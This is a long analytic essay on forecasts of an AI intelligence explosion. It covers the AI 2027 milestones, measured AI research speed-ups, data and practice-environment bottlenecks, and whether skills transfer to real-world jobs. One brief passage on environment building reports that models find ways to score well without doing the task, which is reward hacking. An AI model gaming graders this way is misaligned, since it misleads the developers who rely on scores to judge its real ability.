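The reasoning behind the takeoff is in a companion document, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which defines four milestones. A *superhuman coder* matches the company's best programmer on the coding involved in AI research. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human researcher on 5 per cent of its computing power, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times as quickly. A *superhuman AI researcher* meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments.

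On a logarithmic scale, a *superintelligent AI researcher* is twice as far above the best human researcher as that researcher is above the company's typical one. If the best researcher's work is worth ten times a typical researcher's, the AI's is worth a hundred times the best researcher's. *Artificial superintelligence* has a similar lead over the best human professionals in every cognitive task.

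For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need without any help from AI, with a fixed staff, fixed hardware and no larger training runs. They then estimated how much each kind of AI would speed up improvements in software, and simulated the result, assuming that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027:

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
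|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5-fold | 15% chance of no time, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | |

The forecast therefore fits well over a century of human research into 13 months. Each step needs about five times as much work as the one before, but the speed-up also grows five- to tenfold, so the steps take roughly four, four and five months. The 80 per cent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and the authors later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

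The first speed-up is only fivefold because coding is just part of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that writing code becomes about 100 times faster, but researchers still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next. Some of the gain comes from using the chips better. A company now runs several projects in parallel partly because one team's experiments can use the chips while another team writes code. If code took almost no time to write, the company could give more of its chips to its best projects.

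After that, most of the gain has to come from *research taste*, the skill of choosing useful experiments and learning the right lessons from them. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* assumes that the first superhuman coder will have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, although the definition doesn't require it. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critical essay on the scenario, explains how choosing experiments ten times as well and learning five times as much from each could produce a 50-fold gain, before counting fewer bugs or the early cancellation of failing experiments. Taste is valuable in this account because it gets more out of a fixed supply of chips, which extra copies of a mediocre researcher can't do.

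Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that an AI with superhuman coding skill might still lack research taste. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one, perhaps because its skills transferred. They gave a 55 per cent chance that it would lack some skills because its training had never taught them. Developers would then have to build new reinforcement-learning environments for tasks such as managing a team of AI coders or predicting the result of an experiment before running it. They gave the remaining 30 per cent to a deeper obstacle. For example, research might require learning from little data, and the existing training method might be unable to produce that ability.

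The last step, from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in every field, matters most to whether a narrow route is enough. Kokotajlo and Lifland tracked research skills in their milestones but expected general ability to improve at the same time, so the AI would not start this step as a pure specialist. At 250 times the human pace, it would finish the 95 years of work they estimated for this step in about four and a half months. But their 80 per cent range for that work runs from 2.4 years to a million, and even at 2,000 times the human pace, a million years of work would take 500 years.

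This treats the missing abilities as a problem that more and better research will eventually solve. That is a reasonable way to think about finding a better learning algorithm, but it fits less well where the AI lacks information that someone has to collect, because a superintelligent researcher would not make a two-year clinical trial finish 250 times sooner.

### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project replaced both of its forecasts in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

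The new model gives research taste its own feedback loop. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles when *effective compute*, training compute multiplied by software efficiency, doubles once, and let *β* again measure how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Taste alone can then make progress accelerate if:

$$m > \beta$$

If *m* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.5, each doubling of effective compute makes the AI's research choices about 1.74 times as good and further progress about 1.41 times as hard, so the pace rises by 23 per cent. Lifland's settings gave a 38 per cent chance that *m* would exceed *β*. In the median run, AI took five years to go from automating coding to superintelligence, compared with one year in the 2025 forecast. Lifland's own estimate was about two years and Kokotajlo's about a year and a half, because both thought the model left out some reasons for a faster takeoff.

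The start date was even less certain than the speed. The model extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing a single setting, which controls whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially, could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

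The group's own early grading of AI 2027, which the blog Second Thoughts discussed, put progress at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but that average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The measured speed-up from AI was only 17 per cent of the prediction for that point. The leading companies' revenue was 80 per cent of the prediction at the time of the grading and later exceeded it.

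The forecast dates then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added revenue and coding speed-up as alternatives to the time horizon in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate the speed-up minus one, which is the part that AI adds, so going from 1.5 times to twice the normal speed counts as a doubling. Their dates moved only slightly earlier.

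### Who does the research

The milestones distinguish between carrying out research and deciding what research to do. The companies' own figures suggest that AI has become much better at the first and is beginning to do the second. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its research work, in which the share of tasks that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

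In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher that can make progress on deep learning and alignment by March 2028, which is later than the scenario's date for a superhuman researcher.

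Both companies define these categories themselves, apply them to work that outsiders can't see, and benefit commercially from appearing to be ahead. The index could also rise because staff assign Claude more of the tasks it is good at. A large rise within six months is still hard to explain as only a change in how work is categorized, but the index measures who did the work, not how much the work was worth.

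Outside evidence on the quality of AI agents' research is limited and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, including building and running the experiments, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, and newer models have come out since, but the results fit a system closer to the superhuman coder than to the superhuman researcher.

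Ramez Naam, who estimated that the loop was well below the strength it needs to sustain itself, saw a similar lack of progress in OpenAI's data. He read its models' scores on real research tasks as flat while their scores on public benchmarks were climbing.

### The pace of progress

Automating many research tasks may not speed up progress much, so Anthropic also tracks the pace of progress. The threshold in its safety policy is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic had not found a sustained twofold acceleration when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. The commentator Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the model's system card gives an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5-fold.

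The estimates rose over the following weeks. Infobae reports that the system card of Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an estimate of 1.7-fold, and that METR's November figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. With those models, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi thinks the newer results rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate, though someone looking only at public models could argue this.

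The statistical interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when it includes models from other companies. METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

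Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold is disputed. In November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concludes from the public report that Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

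METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It had access to internal records of data efficiency that no outsider had seen before. However, its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the 11-week investigation, it was not confident in the conclusion, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. The finding also describes a company that can keep buying data, so it is only weak evidence about whether AI could keep improving itself without new data.

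### The forecasters' response

The forecasters changed their minds within a week of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. (If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, measured in doublings, its contribution is a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74.) Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

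The forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose its AI ones. They reached this view by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
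| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's index of automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research productivity from each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost all of these methods depend on data from one company. If METR's estimate using other companies' models is closer to the truth, progress has sped up 1.4-fold, and AI alone accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. That contribution would hardly be surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

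Extrapolation also magnifies small errors. The group considers a case in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026. In that case, the part that AI adds grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it kept growing at that exponential rate, AI would make overall progress five times as fast about eight months later, in the summer of 2027. If the May figure was actually 1.4, the same calculation would give the middle of 2028. Nobody measured the May figure precisely enough to tell which case is right.

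The group acknowledges that it wrote the update quickly and may have made mistakes, but thinks any mistakes are very unlikely to change the overall conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half, and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The update forecasts general ability separately. The group defines a *top-expert-dominating AI* as one better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and its members give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of one arriving before 2028. They evidently expect general ability to follow research ability within months. The METR report, which measured progress on well-specified tasks, gives that expectation much less support.

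### Whether other abilities rose too

The models that are best at coding are mostly strong in other areas too, which suggests that research ability has not yet separated from general ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analyzed the scores of many models on many tests and found one dominant dimension, so that a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that were good at working as agents but less good at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models, from those with the opposite strengths.

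This common factor has two possible causes. Skills may carry over from one field to another, in which case an AI that became superhuman at research would also improve at many other things. Or companies may work on every important benchmark at the same time, so that scores rise together even if improving one skill doesn't help with any other. The correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes, and they lead to different predictions about a company that put all its effort into AI research.

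Time horizons differ more between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared several benchmarks in July 2025. The best models had horizons of an hour or more on many tests of programming, mathematics and science, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Horizons were growing fast in most of the fields compared, though Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly. In the two-ability model, this looks like a link between AI progress and other work that is weak in places but isn't getting weaker. Such a link would delay a broad takeoff without preventing it.

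More recent evidence suggests that AI's performance depends more on how easily a computer can check the work than on the subject. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's horizon is about 20 times longer, and plausibly well over 100 times longer, on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's usual set. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's set. Together, these figures imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked programming than on an AI company's ordinary work, although both are largely software.

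The gap between mathematics and writing is at least as striking. In *AI #196*, a round-up from late November 2026, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem that might have a short answer nobody had found yet. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same round-up, Zvi describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. Language models have seen more writing than anything else, so a shortage of text can't explain the difference, but the lack of a reliable way to score writing might.

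### Whether training on one skill helps with others

Experiments on reinforcement learning test more directly whether gains in one field carry over to others. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that had become good at mathematics showed little of that gain in other fields. The researchers then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways, and found that the training method affected carry-over. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other work, while the version trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at it.

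Carry-over also depends on what the model already knows. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues trained models on six kinds of task. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the models practised in a different field. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and work with tables improved substantially only with direct practice. The first three are more common in pre-training text. Reinforcement learning on one subject may thus bring out knowledge that a model already has of another, but do little where that knowledge is missing.

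This supports part of each side's case. A research-trained AI would probably improve in fields that its pre-training data covered well, even without new data from those fields, but it would probably need practice in fields that the data covered poorly. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models might transfer skills more widely, so the results are better evidence of the pattern than of how strong it is.

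In *Brakes on an intelligence explosion* (2025), a response to *AI 2027*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that scores have risen so quickly across many benchmarks because companies adopt the benchmarks as training goals. Equally fast gains on a test that a company had never trained for would be strong evidence of rising general ability. In practice, fields improve when researchers target them by collecting data, building training environments and correcting the mistakes they find.

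His argument explains several of the differences, because companies have heavily targeted programming and mathematics, where results are valuable and easy to score. His argument is weaker at explaining why reinforcement learning on mathematics alone should help with other subjects, or why models improved so much at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games within months. Companies may have trained on similar games, but some of the improvement probably came from skills that apply widely.

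Kokotajlo and Lifland could accept much of this. They estimated only a 15 per cent chance that coding skill would bring research skill with it, and a more than 50 per cent chance that new training environments would be needed. If researchers have to target each field, automated researchers could do it faster than people. To improve at physics, a superintelligent researcher could write thousands of practice problems and check the answers by calculation. This would be much harder for managing a hospital ward or negotiating a contract, because the cases and the judgement of what counts as a good decision usually come from people who do the work.

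## Can a closed data centre produce general superintelligence?

Suppose an AI company has fully automated its research, with thousands of AI researchers working inside its data centres. The company has little contact with the rest of the economy. It doesn't sell its newest models or collect records from hospitals, law firms or factories. Two essays from 2026 disagree about what would follow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed predicts systems that excel at tests and fail at most real work. In an article for Forethought, Tom Davidson predicts a superhuman AI researcher that would invent a way of learning so efficient that AI would soon gain most other skills.

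### Practice and missing records

Reed starts from the premise that people need practice to get good at most things. He thinks AI models likewise get good at whatever developers let them practise, not at everything at once. Models can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are nowhere near able to practise law. If reinforcement learning taught broad skills, he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now.

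That is too strong, because practice in one subject does help with some others, mainly those the pre-training text covered well. Reed's next premise is that the text contains descriptions, commentary and advice about most work, but no record of anyone doing it. Programming is the main exception, because a program is itself text. He illustrates the premise with the game Dominion, which Claude writes convincing strategy advice about but does not play very well. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

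To show how much the record of past work matters, Reed asks how well AI would program if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the missing material. Even ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks most other occupations now lack a comparable record.

The comparison probably overstates the shortage. Advice is a poor substitute for practice, but it can reduce how much practice a learner needs. A model that has read everything about Dominion might need far fewer games to become good at it than one that has read nothing about it.

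### How developers make practice tasks

Where no record exists, developers can build a reinforcement-learning environment. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about this work for Epoch AI's newsletter. To teach office skills, for example, a supplier might build a working copy of a spreadsheet program and write tasks such as summarising revenue by region. The supplier also needs a *grader*, usually a program or another model, to score the results. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging service, can cost $300,000.

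AI companies can afford these prices. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

Quality is a bigger problem than cost. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, so graders need many revisions. At Mechanize, a start-up that makes programming tasks, one engineer takes about a week to produce each task, and most of that time goes to quality checks. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for several leading developers, said that a shortage of experts holds the work back. But one founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage.

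Tasks also become less useful as models improve, so each stronger model needs harder ones. A model learns nothing from a task that it always fails or always passes. Developers therefore want it to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first, and may drop the task once it succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

AI can do a growing share of this work. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes over 32,000 programming tasks that software built without a person checking each one. At Mechanize's rate of a week per task, one engineer would take more than 600 years to make that many, although Mechanize checks its tasks much more carefully. *Echoverse* (2026) describes a system that uses a model's attempts to train the model and to repair the environment, the tasks and the grader. Training in twelve of these environments raised a small model's score from 36.5 to 67.1 per cent across fourteen sets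 of tests.

These results are evidence against Reed's claim that developers have to add skills one patch at a time. But the programming tasks come from the recorded history of more than 3,600 software projects, and Reed says other work lacks this kind of record. The small model in *Echoverse* still finished up to 14 points behind the much larger model it learned from, and a leading model would have no such model to learn from.

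### Work that nobody can repeat

Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that current training methods need many attempts at a task from the same starting point, as well as a way to check the result. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a program, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would block them. Patel thinks this is an underrated reason why AI has improved more slowly at operating computers than at programming. He expects AI to solve the problem by building accurate copies of websites.

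Nobody can copy an election, a court case or a new business in the same way. A losing candidate can't rerun the campaign with one speech changed to see whether the result changes. Patel concludes that AI will need to learn from very few examples. Some human politicians become very good after taking part in only a handful of elections. An AI that learned as efficiently could do the same if people let it take part.

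Reed objects that even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency can't help a learner that has no relevant data. This is a good argument against such skills appearing inside a closed data centre, but it has little bearing on how long an efficient learner would take to acquire them once the company gave it access to real work.

Simulation might provide practice without that access, but Reed thinks that for some tasks even an extremely intelligent simulator would fail. For example, what customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they have not yet made. Reed borrows this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that markets reveal information that no central planner could collect beforehand. Reed's own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game of about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for it and finds his plans useless within minutes.

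The argument is strongest for selling, campaigning and negotiating. It is much weaker for proving theorems or finding flaws in software, where success doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Even in social fields, an AI only has to do better than its competitors, which doesn't require predicting everyone perfectly. In the board game Twilight Imperium, for example, one player wins even though all of them face the same uncertainty.

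Patel describes a compromise he calls *dreaming*, in which a model uses a little real experience to build a simulation and then practises inside it. EfficientZero, a program for Atari video games, similarly played dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for the same time. Patel considers using this approach for real work much more speculative, because the world is far harder to simulate.

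Reed also doubts that AI researchers could tell whether they were making progress. If Claude 8 designed a training method to make Claude 9 a better politician, it could judge the result only by test scores. He notes that on SWE-bench, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. The gap could be much wider in politics. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it.

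An AI company can test its models on some real work of its own, such as writing software, handling legal matters and marketing its products. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that this makes the company its own customer. These activities would test some valuable skills, but not surgery or running a factory.

### Davidson's three phases

Davidson accepts more of Reed's argument than the title of his article suggests. He divides future progress into three phases, each with its own data problems:

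| Phase | What happens | Data that could run short | Effect Davidson expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Companies add compute and data until AI matches human researchers | Examples of good research judgement and of the many other parts of the job | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | AI rapidly becomes superhuman at AI research inside a data centre | Material on new methods, and examples better than the best human work | Slower progress that still accelerates |
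| Broad deployment | AI learns thousands of jobs across the economy | Records of those jobs | Automation of most work in competitive industries within about a year |

The explosion starts at roughly *AI-human parity*, when a company's AIs alone could make progress as fast as its human researchers could without recent AI. People and AIs have different strengths, so Davidson guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour and compute matter equally, this would make software progress about three times as fast. He estimates that overall AI progress would be about twice as fast.

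He expects this phase to produce a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's, which the company would then apply to data from real work, rather than an AI that already knows how to run a hospital. He and Reed agree that an AI trained in a completely closed data centre would lack many skills. They disagree about whether the data centre could produce such a good learner, and how long that learner would need in the outside world.

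### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson's *human-quality ceiling* is the quality of the best training material that developers can easily get from experts or from things people have made. Developers brought training data closer to this ceiling by filtering out poor web pages and later by paying specialists for demonstrations. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models.

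Once AI is better than the bankers, their demonstrations no longer help much. AI then has to create better ones, perhaps by thinking for a long time and training its successor on the results. This takes a lot of compute, but it may work because, according to Forethought's article, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Experts already build environments with tasks they couldn't do themselves. Davidson adds that training data in many fields is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect of reaching it may be small.

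The *paradigm tax* is the disadvantage AIs face when they adopt methods that human writing doesn't cover. Today's models understand the Transformer because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it, not just the original paper. If AIs invented a replacement, their successors might have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. AIs that had matched human researchers on the old methods could then fall below that level on the new one.

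The company could address the tax by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by making its models learn more efficiently, but either would slow other research. It could also avoid unfamiliar methods, but would then miss some of the best improvements. Davidson expects the tax to disappear once AI learns as efficiently as people do.

### Whether the delay is the same at every step

Davidson's claim that these obstacles wouldn't stop the acceleration depends on each step lengthening by about the same proportion. In his example, a four-month step becomes six months, and a one-month step becomes one and a half months.

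This example leaves a wide margin for error. If the first step took six months, the obstacles would cancel the acceleration only if they made the second step six times as long, rather than one and a half times. The margin is much smaller if the research loop is only just strong enough to accelerate. In the software-only model with a return to research of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so a handicap that grew by 15 per cent per doubling would cancel the acceleration.

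The handicap may grow for a while. The old tutorials would still be useful if the first replacement for the Transformer resembled it, but they might be almost worthless after several more inventions. Producing training data could also take up more of the company's compute. Transformer reports guesses that data generation already uses about 20 per cent of it. If that share rose to 50 per cent, the compute left for everything else would fall by more than a third. One such rise would cause a single slowdown, as Davidson expects, but repeated rises would make each step harder than the last.

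Other effects would reduce the handicap. Better learners need fewer examples of each new method, and faster AIs can write those examples sooner. Davidson also considers whether passing the human-quality ceiling could speed up progress. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, this has already been slowing progress, and the slowdown would end once AI passed the ceiling. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

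The loop may therefore be most vulnerable early in the explosion, when AI has moved beyond human knowledge but still learns inefficiently. Davidson estimates that data problems would at most double the length of the explosion, but he bases this on judgement rather than a model. He also thinks scale-dependent improvements could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but he classes them as a compute problem.

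### Whether research needs scarce data too

A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter argues that research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which may require human-like sample efficiency. In that case, an intelligence explosion would depend on an ability that it is supposed to produce.

Davidson partly anticipates this. When AI first reaches parity, he expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. AIs working without people would have to rely on constant checks and very long thinking. He thinks this would slow them down a lot, but that their advantages elsewhere would make up for it. This answer is plausible at parity but less convincing later, when people may no longer understand the research well enough to help.

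Reed told Transformer that AI research requires many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running huge computing clusters and producing chips. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that even then, the company would need months of recordings to begin, and that its first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such delays to add several years to a takeoff.

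Reed's case is weakest on collecting data for research skills. Chip production is a poor example because, in a software-only explosion, the company uses the chips it already has. For most other research skills, an AI company is unusually well placed to collect data. Its researchers work on computers, so it can record their screens, see where AI makes mistakes and test corrections on real projects.

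Research data from experiments at the scale of the leading models would still be scarce. Recording every researcher's screen wouldn't produce more of it, and neither would adding AI researchers without adding compute. If good judgement about large models depends on seeing the results of many large experiments, automated researchers would lack the same experience that people lack now.

### Collecting data from real jobs

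For the deployment phase, Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which he says would give AI 300 years of experience. The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 months is about 333 years of ordinary full-time work.

Covering a thousand occupations would take a million people. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost the company $10 billion, roughly half of what OpenAI was expected to spend on research compute in 2026, according to Barber and Denain. A large company could probably afford it.

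However, the 333 years of work would be recorded in four-month pieces, so no recording would cover a full financial year or show how a decision turned out two years later. The AI could watch different people at different stages of a project, and company records would fill some of the gaps, but it would still see few complete examples of early choices leading to late results.

The plan also depends on the explosion having produced an efficient learner. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current methods. A model might solve this by keeping its experience in context instead of changing its weights, but this takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel estimates that an hour of video uses about a million tokens, so four months of one person's work would use about 700 million. Llama 3 70B, an older model from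 Meta, needs 320 kilobytes per token of context. At that rate, one person's recordings would fill more than 200 terabytes. Newer designs can use less, but the model would still have to compress its experience heavily.

Davidson worries more about companies refusing to share their data, because the data often gives them an advantage over competitors. He gives the example of three sandwich firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, and the third firm could demand $4 because its data would be scarce. The two sellers would share the remaining $1, less than the $2 they earned before. Even if all three agreed to sell for $3 each, any one of them could earn more by holding out for $4.

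He still expects most companies in competitive industries to give in, because a firm without AI would struggle against rivals that had it. An AI company could also train a separate model for each customer, so that the customer's data never helped a competitor. This would slow learning, since the AI company couldn't combine data from different firms.

If an intelligence explosion would otherwise take a year, it would take two under Davidson's upper estimate for data problems. If automating most work in competitive industries takes another year, the total is three years, which is still a rapid takeoff. According to Transformer, sceptics think the necessary breakthroughs might take five years, twenty years or longer.

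### Self-driving cars

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect learning from the real world to be much slower. One of their main examples is the self-driving car. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, self-driving cars improved through repeated experience, as AlphaZero did, but this took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slowed each round of learning.

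A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads in 1986, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the development of Waymo's cars back 20 years. Prospect attributes the delay partly to the number of unusual situations on the road. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that it will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations.

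Davidson can reply that self-driving cars needed far more practice than a teenager because they learned inefficiently, so their history is weak evidence about a system that learns as well as a person.

It is stronger evidence about how long it takes to check that a system is safe. Suppose a regulator wants 95 per cent confidence that a car has a serious accident less than once in a million miles. The company needs about three million miles without such an accident, however quickly the car learned to drive. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in a month. For a limit of one accident in 100 million miles, the same fleet would need more than eight years.

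This kind of check can't be done inside a closed data centre, and sample efficiency doesn't shorten it. But the check affects when people will trust an AI with dangerous work more than when the AI becomes able to do it. Checks could be much quicker in bookkeeping, where people can easily correct most mistakes.

### The transfer test

Davidson's argument depends on whether a learning method developed on digital tasks would also work on physical and social ones. He says that learning methods generalise well, even though trained networks generalise badly. AlphaZero's method worked for several games, and the Transformer works for text, images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved on the savannah but can learn abstract mathematics.

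AlphaZero and the Transformer are less helpful examples than they seem, because Davidson's argument requires a method that can learn from little data in a new field. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to learn each new game, and Transformers usually need large amounts of data in each field. The ability to learn from little data may depend on assumptions that suit some tasks better than others, as the human advantage in video games seems to.

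The brain is a better example of general intelligence because it learns many things efficiently. But it evolved in the physical and social world and only later turned out to be good at abstract work. An AI developed on code and simulations would have to transfer its abilities in the opposite direction, from abstract work to the physical and social world.

Davidson proposes testing this directly. AI researchers would develop a learning method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics. They would then try it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks. They would keep revising the method until it transferred well. Reed doubts that a data centre would have real problems varied enough to show which method was best.

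Goodhart's law could also undermine repeated testing. If researchers revised a method many times to improve its results on accounting software, that software would no longer be an independent test, so they would have to reserve some other fields for a final test. They would also have to measure how much experience the AI needed compared with a person, because a high score after a million attempts would not be evidence of efficient learning. Another drawback of World of Warcraft is that models have probably read a lot about it.

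The researchers could test these views by leaving the method unchanged and having the AI learn an unfamiliar office job, a laboratory technique and how to negotiate with real people. Learning all three from about as much experience as a person needs would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. Reed's case would be stronger if the method did well on new office software but still needed vast amounts of data for laboratory work and negotiation, or if success in simulated negotiations didn't lead to better deals with people.

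The results could also differ between physical and social work. Physics is the same everywhere, and engineers already have good simulators for parts of it, but people change their behaviour in response to the AI. If a method transferred to laboratory work but not to negotiation, it would support a takeoff in much of science and engineering, while progress in business and politics would still depend on experience with people.

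## Takeoff through wide deployment

An AI could get experience with people by doing ordinary jobs. If many copies learned from their work and shared the results, they would get practice that isn't available in a closed data centre. Reed thinks AI can't gain most skills any other way. Some economists add that the money from such work could help start a takeoff even if automated research were too weak to do so alone.

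### One AI that learns every job

Patel (2025) raises the idea of a takeoff through deployment in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, find clips and help with essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and they didn't get better with practice. A model could pick up his preferences after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but it lost them when the session ended. His human editors kept improving because they noticed small things for themselves.

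He compares giving a model better instructions to teaching the saxophone by having each student play until the first mistake and then leave, while the next student reads notes on what went wrong before trying. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

Suppose developers solved this problem, and an AI could learn on the job as a person does. Companies would put copies of it to work in many occupations. Each copy would learn from its own successes and mistakes, and the developer would then combine what the copies had learned, so that in effect one AI would be learning all those jobs at once. Patel thinks such a system might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even without further progress in algorithms. He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion.

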